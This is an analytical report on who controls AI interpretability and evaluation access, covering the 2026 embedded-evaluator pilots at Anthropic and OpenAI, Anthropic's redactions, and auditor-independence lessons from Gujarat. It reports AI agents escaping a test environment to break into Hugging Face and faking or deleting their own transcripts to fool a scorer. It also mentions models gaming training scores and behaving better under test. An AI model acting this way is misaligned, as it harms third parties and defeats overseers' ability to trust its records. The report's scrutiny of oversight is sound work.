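OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, an interpretability startup, are firmer evidence of a financial interest. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while their staff were scrambling to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that the talks concerned a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work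 of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned the purchase down because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, by other means.

A firm that has discussed selling itself for more than $5 billion has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with the buyer. Refusing the money is some evidence of independence, perhaps better evidence than a written policy. There is also a conflict in the other direction, because OpenAI is letting Goodfire look inside its training runs while Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, is an investor in Goodfire. OpenAI's protocols for the programme cover conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, and in this case they may protect OpenAI more than anyone else.

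The public can still benefit from this work. If Goodfire finds the cause of a dangerous behavior during training and OpenAI removes it, hundreds of millions of users are safer, even if they never hear about it. But if OpenAI decides not to remove it, users will probably learn about it only if Goodfire publishes the finding.

### Who can read a model's reasoning

A raw chain of thought is ordinary text that can be read without special tools, so who benefits from it depends largely on who may read it. The developer's staff and automated monitors can read it. Users of the large American chatbots see a summary or, in some products, only the answer. Outside evaluators have to negotiate access. For its six weeks inside OpenAI, Transluce obtained "privileged access" to a handful of models, including their raw chains of thought (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

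When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the raw text of the model's reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of using the text to monitor the model.

The competitive reason is easy to believe, because a developer that has spent heavily on teaching a model to reason doesn't want to help its rivals do the same. Another company can train its own model on the written reasoning of a better one, a technique known as distillation, and models learn more from worked steps than from answers alone. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, demonstrated distillation in January 2025 by training much smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. The small models improved greatly at mathematics.

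The monitoring reason has some merit, because if users could read every line, the developer would feel pressure to train the model to write reasoning that looks polite and sensible. A model with a bad plan might then learn to keep the plan out of the text, and the developer would lose one of its best warnings of such plans. But showing the text to a few hundred researchers under a confidentiality agreement would create far less of this pressure, so the argument is much stronger for hiding raw reasoning from the public than for hiding it from everyone outside the company.

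Presentation also matters, because raw reasoning can be rambling and repetitive and may contain false starts or remarks that would embarrass the company in a screenshot. Summaries are more pleasant to read. People in the exam-question experiment by Palod and colleagues found them more helpful than raw chains, though they judged the answers no better with them.

Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning mainly lose the chance to notice what was left out. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to add up a charity's spending, and the model writes in its reasoning that one file would not open and that it will guess the missing figure. A summary might reduce this to "reviewed the accounts and calculated the total", which gives the user no reason to check the guessed figure. A good summary would mention the guess, but the user can't tell whether a summary is good without seeing the original reasoning.

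Outside researchers can no longer study the most capable models this way except on the developer's terms. They can study R1 and other open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read, but these may lack the newest behaviors of the leading closed models.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed that even complete access to the text has limits. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post on the two published reports, notes that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not question the model either.

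Meanwhile, the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained some successful fakery, all of it small in scale. It could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

Henry argues that somebody should have been reading the model's internal activity, but that may have been unrealistic. Only months before, Google DeepMind's researchers had written that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with cases like this one, in which a large model acts as an agent in a complicated environment over long chains of thought.

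### Does everyone want the same thing from a model?

The best argument for leaving these tools with developers is that developers, like everyone else, want models they can control. An AI company does not profit from a model that deceives its engineers or breaks into other companies, whereas a bank may profit from an explanation that misleads an applicant. On this view, developers have the access, expertise and motive to do the work, and everyone else can benefit from it without seeing it, as airline passengers benefit from engine inspections.

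The July incident supports part of this. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and OpenAI faced a scandal and had to admit that its agents had got out of control. Both would have been better off if OpenAI had caught the agents early, so the setting was cooperative in Bordt and colleagues' sense.

But Henry quotes OpenAI's finding that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running then. OpenAI had every reason to want that warning and still went without it, so a developer that shares the public's interest in monitoring may not hold that interest as strongly.

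An invented example shows how far a developer's interests can differ from everyone else's. A developer can release a model now or spend three months on further interpretability work. Releasing now earns it an extra $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of an incident that would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $200 billion. The developer's expected loss is $200 million, so it comes out $800 million ahead. The expected loss to others is $2 billion, so the developer and everyone else together come out $1.2 billion behind, leaving aside whatever customers gain from having the model sooner. The developer doesn't want the incident, but it would bear only about a tenth of the cost, and it decides when the model is safe enough.

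Commercial harms are a worse problem for the argument because the developer may not want to remove the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered people excessively. The users who tried it before release had seemed to like it, and flattery probably brings people back. Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the update after internal testing had failed to stop it, but a subtler version might not have been ridiculed.

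Interpretability could serve users or the company's commercial interests. If researchers found a feature that becomes active when a user is lonely, the safety team could use it to make the model suggest calling a friend, while the growth team could use it to prolong the conversation. None of the records described here documents the second use, but a company would be unlikely to disclose it in a system card.

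The argument fails for a model built to favour its owner. Such a model might recommend the company's products, treat opponents of the company's critics leniently on political questions, or follow secret instructions from one executive. Outsiders have reason to fear this model because its owner can control it perfectly.

A little arithmetic shows why the owner's own tests can't help with this. Start with an accidental hidden aim, which the developer would want to find. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that the model has one, that the tools catch such aims 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and that the developer reports honestly. After a clean report, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is

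(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. The report has told outsiders a good deal.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner deliberately put a bias in the model. The owner would publish a clean report whether or not it had done so, so the chance is still 1% after people read the report. Even if better tools caught 99.9% of hidden aims instead of 80%, only the owner would know more about the model than before.

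A large company can't easily keep such a secret from all of its researchers, any of whom might leak it, and a false statement about catastrophic risk can now bring penalties in California. But a leak depends on somebody's courage, and fewer people may be in a position to notice anything as companies hand more of their research to AI systems. If an employee or a foreign spy planted a bias without the company's knowledge, the company would want to find it, and in that case its tools would help everyone.

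### Open models and open tools

AI developers give away much of their interpretability work, which is the strongest evidence against the view that interpretability belongs to them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) announced an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Kola Ayonrinde led the project in Anthropic's Fellows programme.

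A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The original Jacobian lens averages the Jacobians from many positions in a body of text, which gives one fixed translation for each layer of the network. Some positions are very noisy and spoil the average. The newer J++ lens sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it was better than the original at bringing out the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

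Anyone can download the code and the finished lenses. Visitors to Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability work, can also try the tool in an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from China. A student with a browser can therefore use a leading AI company's method within weeks of its invention.

Ai2, a non-profit institute, publishes the data and code behind its models as well as the weights. In September 2026 it reported that Goodfire had used these materials to study preference training, in which a model learns from examples of better and worse answers. Goodfire predicted how the training would change the model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour back to individual examples, and tested fixes that kept the broader gains in ability. Goodfire has since taken much the same kind of work into OpenAI, where other people cannot repeat it and dispute the result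 as they can with Ai2's model.

It is unclear how many people outside the companies use such tools. Anthropic gives no figures for the lens, and a download count would show little about what people did with it. The likely users are other researchers, who gain a great deal because they can find faults in the tools, train for jobs in the field and publish results that developers would not have commissioned. Developers gain free improvements and trained recruits, so sharing the tools is also in their interest.

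The larger limit is that outsiders can use these tools only on models whose weights they have. Researchers may learn something general about how language models represent lies from a lens fitted to Qwen, but they can't use it to tell whether Claude or GPT-6 is lying. Anthropic has released the tools but not its models' weights, both for commercial reasons and for safety, since anyone with the weights of a very capable model could remove its safeguards.

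Open weights would help the refused borrower slightly. If our vendor had built its loan software on an open model, an expert working for the borrower could study that model without asking permission, and might discover that it treats certain surnames as a sign of risk. The vendor's adjustments, the bank's instructions to the software and the borrower's file would still be private. But the expert would have good grounds, which most applicants lack at a first hearing, for asking a court to order their disclosure.

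## The 2026 pilots that placed outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anyone can run an interpretability tool on an open-weight model, but outsiders need the developer's permission to examine the internals of Claude or GPT-6. Until recently, developers often let outsiders test only the finished model, shortly before its release. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and use internal records.

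### From the finished model to the company

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 followed the older arrangement. OpenAI supplied the model through an online interface, with its raw chain of thought, and updated its written answers to a questionnaire about risk. In a note on independence, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. A right of approval gives a company more power than a right to redact, because the company can object to conclusions as well as to the disclosure of secrets.

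METR had already tried something more ambitious. From 16 February to 16 March, it assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", meaning AI agents running outside their developer's control, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the redactions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the danger depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave better. Apollo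 had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and on 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, uses "employee-like access" to mean access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. METR had already begun the most complete of the pilots at Anthropic on 12 August.

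OpenAI soon named four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for assessors, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Security researchers commonly grant software companies such a delay because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but when a finding is about a company's conduct, the delay mostly gives the company time to prepare its answer.

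### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that helps build better AI could keep accelerating progress, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted until 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

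Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access: measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive the chance to try the unreleased models, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning about them but had to take the underlying test scores largely on trust.

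Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. They based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
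| METR's overall judgement | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. Brinsa points out that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. A slow period before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was. METR thought the lower figure of 1.4 might be due to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

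METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of work from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident, however, that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

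In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the result, so the company's speedup can be much smaller than an individual's.

The public mostly received a simpler version of the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, included that restriction and added that the findings may not carry over to more complex real-world work.

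### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publication. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The findings did depend on it, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks, although one of METR's main conclusions was that it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further.

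METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a table shows readers the gaps more clearly than blacked-out lines do. But METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld the details because they were confidential and could help rival companies build AI faster. That reason reflects both Anthropic's interest in not helping its competitors and the interest of anyone who worries about the speed of AI development and doesn't want the fastest methods to spread. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made both points in public and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

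The loan example suggested that secrecy is legitimate when someone with no stake in the secret can examine what the company withholds and has the power to intervene. Anthropic meets the first condition, since METR saw the evidence, but not the second, because METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Mowshowitz, who would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any assessment, proposed that Congress use its power to demand the full version. Congress could act on it but might be less able than METR to keep it confidential.

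Because of the redactions, everyone else has to take on trust a claim they could otherwise have partly checked. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A reader who doesn't trust METR has only the benchmark analysis, whose results range from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9 (nearly a tripling). Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the hidden evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

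There is some reason to trust METR here. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was at least not confirming what it already believed. The team also published its internal disagreement and the analyses that produced lower figures.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR's second publication of 5 November is a better test of whether the public had been well informed. Anthropic had issued a public report in August on the risks of its models and given METR a private version. METR reviewed the section on automated research and compared the two versions.

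Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public version at the time as saying that AI assistance had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it had doubled the speed. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

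The public version was true, since 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic had several true ways to describe its estimate and published one that sounded safer than the others. A bank can likewise tell an applicant about income and leave out debt. The difference was small, but readers would notice a factor of two, and Anthropic said it was below that figure more confidently in public than in private.

(The August figures and METR's October estimate are not quite the same measurement. The first compares Anthropic's research with what it would have been without AI's help, and the second compares the improvement of its models with their improvement in earlier years. Two results close to 2 therefore don't confirm each other as neatly as they seem to.)

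The wording affected how people judged the company's safety commitments. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought it looked as if Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

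Anthropic deserves some credit for letting this become public. The passages from the private version were non-public, so Anthropic could have redacted them from METR's review, but it left them in. Its redactions may have hidden other differences, but they did not remove everything embarrassing.

An earlier review shows that evaluators can find flaws in a company's evidence without working on its premises. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the same section in Anthropic's February report, based on the report and additional non-public material. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other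 evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published this criticism together with an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. The November work, by contrast, required the company's internal measurements, which a reviewer of the public report could not have obtained.

### The agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One, Goodfire, works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The other three work more like outside examiners, and the table lists their terms as the assessors, OpenAI and NPR have described them. A dash means that none of these sources has described the term, though the agreement may still include it.

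| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far; a further test of its monitors to follow | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Duration | Four months, six people | – | Six weeks |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and saved versions from training | Saved versions from the one run | A handful, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally |
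| Staff contact | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | – | Not among the listed terms |
| Payment | – | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| OpenAI approves the evaluators | – | – | Yes |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
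| Publishing results on unreleased models | – | – | Not allowed |
| Appeals | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI's dispute procedure | To OpenAI's executives and a board committee, or to the committee directly |
| Right to describe restrictions | Yes | – | Yes |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a task and learns from the ones that score well. It can also learn to cheat the scoring, so this training is a sensible place to look for bad behaviour. Within the selected run, METR sets its own priorities, searches the records and tries to provoke failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that it takes no compensation for such work, though companies provide access and let it use their models for free.

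Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

Apollo's most unusual restriction is that it may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could search the monitor's records and publish what it found. If the records were missing, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's remark. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since casual remarks are often wrong, but it also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about itself. If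 OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce has the most restrictive known publication term. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may publish results only about released models. If Transluce found that the internal model deceived its supervisors, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full, unredacted findings. The public would not learn of the deception from Transluce's report, even though the dangers of internal use were one of the main arguments for putting evaluators inside companies.

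Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will therefore know about any refusal, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse. The economists' argument about silence is more likely to hold here than for a refused loan applicant, who can't tell that anything is missing.

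These terms are also better than the ones METR accepted in June. OpenAI can no longer ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, whereas OpenAI's communications staff had to approve all of METR's earlier post. The harder cases will be findings that are both unfavourable and confidential.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to that of an employee. NPR reported the same complaint from several critics. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing."

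This is the strongest criticism of the pilots, because a narrow assignment works well only if someone already knows where the problem is. An accountant allowed to inspect only one bank account can be thorough and never learn that a second exists, while an employee might hear about it from a colleague. The July incident was partly a failure of this kind, since OpenAI had not been running the monitoring that would have warned it. An assessor assigned only to the alignment tests might never have asked about the monitoring.

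Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, defended the access, saying the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, the ones most important for assessing "key, relevant and timely safety claims". A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

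A narrow start is defensible for a pilot, because OpenAI has secrets to protect and giving six people free access to every system would be a security risk. But Altman promised more than that in September. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI let in credible evaluators without being forced to, but he thinks the programme falls short of Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its promises under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

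The dispute also concerns three employees who worked on safety and whom OpenAI had fired by 9 October. They later said they were worried that the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

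Korbak knows first-hand what outside investigators need from OpenAI, but he also has an obvious reason to be angry with it. The order of events does not show that OpenAI fired the three because of their views on evaluators. Still, an evaluator inside the company depends on employees being frank, and they may now wonder what will happen to them if they are.

### Who controls the findings

The evaluators do well on several of the four tests, but the public does well on none because it learns only what remains after a company's redactions.

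| Arrangement | Who chooses the content? | Who may see it? | Who can check it? | Who can act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR chose the methods and conclusions; Anthropic chose which evidence to release | METR saw the evidence it was given; the public sees the conclusions and part of the evidence | METR, using Anthropic's records | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, within agreed questions; OpenAI decides which employee statements to confirm | The public, after redaction | Apollo, with its own tests and the access OpenAI grants | OpenAI |
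| METR at OpenAI | METR, within one training run | The public, after redaction | METR, which can sample the model at different stages of training | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, within the access OpenAI grants | The board committee in full; the public only for released models, after redaction | Transluce, which may use some of its own tests | OpenAI, including the board committee |

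METR will be able to check its findings more easily at OpenAI, where it can sample the model itself, than at Anthropic, where it worked from records and interviews. An evaluator can catch a false or mistaken record more easily if it can repeat the measurement. But METR studied the pace of the whole company's progress at Anthropic, while its first assignment at OpenAI covers a single run. Neither arrangement is clearly better, and an evaluator would want both direct access to the model and a company-wide scope.

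Transluce's terms are best on who may see the findings, because people with authority over the company will receive everything. How much this helps depends on the committee, whose job is independent oversight but which belongs to the foundation's board and so is still part of OpenAI's own structure. If the committee did nothing about an alarming report, Transluce could disclose that redactions had affected its conclusions, but under its agreement it still could not publish results about the internal model.

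None of the evaluators can delay a release or make a company change its training, so all four arrangements favor the developer on the last test. Outsiders can act only indirectly, by using what the evaluators publish. For example, NPR reports that the findings from METR's assessment of Anthropic led some people to call for new regulation of AI that helps build more powerful AI. The published report was redacted, and the people debating regulation can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

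These pilots deal with loss of control and catastrophic risk, and none of the assignments covers lending, hiring or unequal treatment. A refused loan applicant may benefit a great deal from them, but only as everyone does if a dangerous model stays under control. The pilots provide nothing that would help the applicant dispute the refusal.

### Findings from the inside, and the limits of a few cases

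METR's work told the public things it could hardly have learned from published documents. The clearest example is how unreleased models changed the evidence about the rate of progress. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The scores of newer internal models made a lasting acceleration look more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

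Anthropic told METR when each model became available to most of its employees, and these dates mattered as much as the scores. They let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. People who follow only product launches learn about models late, when a model may already have spent months helping to build its successor.

The other finding that required access was the difference between the two versions of the August risk report. Readers of the public version could not know that Anthropic's own central estimate was so close to two.

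But METR's assessment is the only one of these projects with published results. Transluce's six-week project was due to start in early December, and Apollo's four-month project will run into 2027. One completed case at a company that volunteered can't show how evaluators would fare at a company with something worse to hide. Such a company would be less likely to invite them, or would give them a safer question to study.

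METR's main finding was also a fairly easy test of Anthropic's willingness to be examined, since investors may well have been pleased to read that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. A harder test would be a finding that made it difficult to release a profitable model, such as evidence that the model behaved well only when it suspected it was being tested. Nobody yet knows whether a developer would let an evaluator publish such a finding a week before launch or would call it confidential.

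An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the company for access. METR lists 15 evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and it carried out 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR therefore needs continued invitations to study the leading closed models, and any evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful during its first visit. OpenAI plans to give METR a further assignment, according to Mowshowitz, and Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027. None of this shows that either group has softened a finding, and METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that it hasn't.

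## Ways to keep oversight tools independent, and the evidence for them

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back is in much the same position as a pollution auditor whose client is the factory it audits. Economists tested a remedy for the auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their experiment is probably the best available evidence on how to make an auditor independent.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

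Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences.

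In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these rules achieved very little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors presumably skipped some readings. The researchers had engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while the colleges found that 59% did.

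The researchers and the regulator then moved about half of 473 plants, picked at random, to a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

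| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit (all pollutants) | 29% | About 5% |
| Plants that auditors placed just below the limit (particulates) | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that the colleges found just below the limit (particulates) | 19% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from a more honest set of firms. It was incomplete, because auditors under the new system still reported far too many plants as just below the limit.

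The plants responded to truthful reports by polluting less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts because the regulator was much more likely to punish large violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

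Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They later reported that the Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the results could fade if auditors and colleges began to collude.

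### From factories to AI companies

The 2026 pilots have adopted little of this design.

| | New system in Gujarat | Evaluators inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund | Varies; METR and Transluce refuse payment |
| Who repeats the measurements | Engineering colleges | Nobody, under the known terms |
| What accuracy earns | A bonus | A good reputation |
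| Who can punish the company | The state regulator | Nobody within the arrangement |

Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because the company can still choose a different evaluator next time. Duflo and colleagues argue that repeat checks alone would be a weak remedy, because a reputation for leniency helps auditors get work as long as plants choose their auditors.

The closest proposal for AI is the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. A clearinghouse could collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators itself. Developers might reply that they have no reason to trust the assigned evaluators with their secrets.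 Letting developers reject an evaluator for a stated conflict of interest, with someone else judging the objection, would address most of that concern.

Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms served hundreds of similar plants. Only a handful of developers lead the field, and few evaluators are qualified to examine them. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated clients such as banks, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years.

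A deeper difficulty with repeat checks is that they need an agreed method of measurement. Two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that somebody cheated. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different answers, and a bonus for agreement would encourage both to be conventional.

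The Gujarat design suits loan refusals much better. A bank sends thousands of similar refusal letters, and an examiner with access to the model can check whether the stated reasons match it. If 5% of the letters gave false reasons, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The examiner would need few staff, but someone would have to punish the bank for any false reasons the examiner found.

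Politicians have been reluctant to take the choice of auditor away from the company. Duflo and colleagues note that, during the debates over the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Congress left that requirement out of the Act.

### What an evaluator needs to see

Even an evaluator the company didn't choose can fail if the company decides what the evaluator sees. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access.

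| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's inputs | Tests of behaviour, including attempts to provoke failures |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger attacks, interpretability, and searches for abilities that safety training has hidden |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to its cause, and finding what the company's own tests missed |

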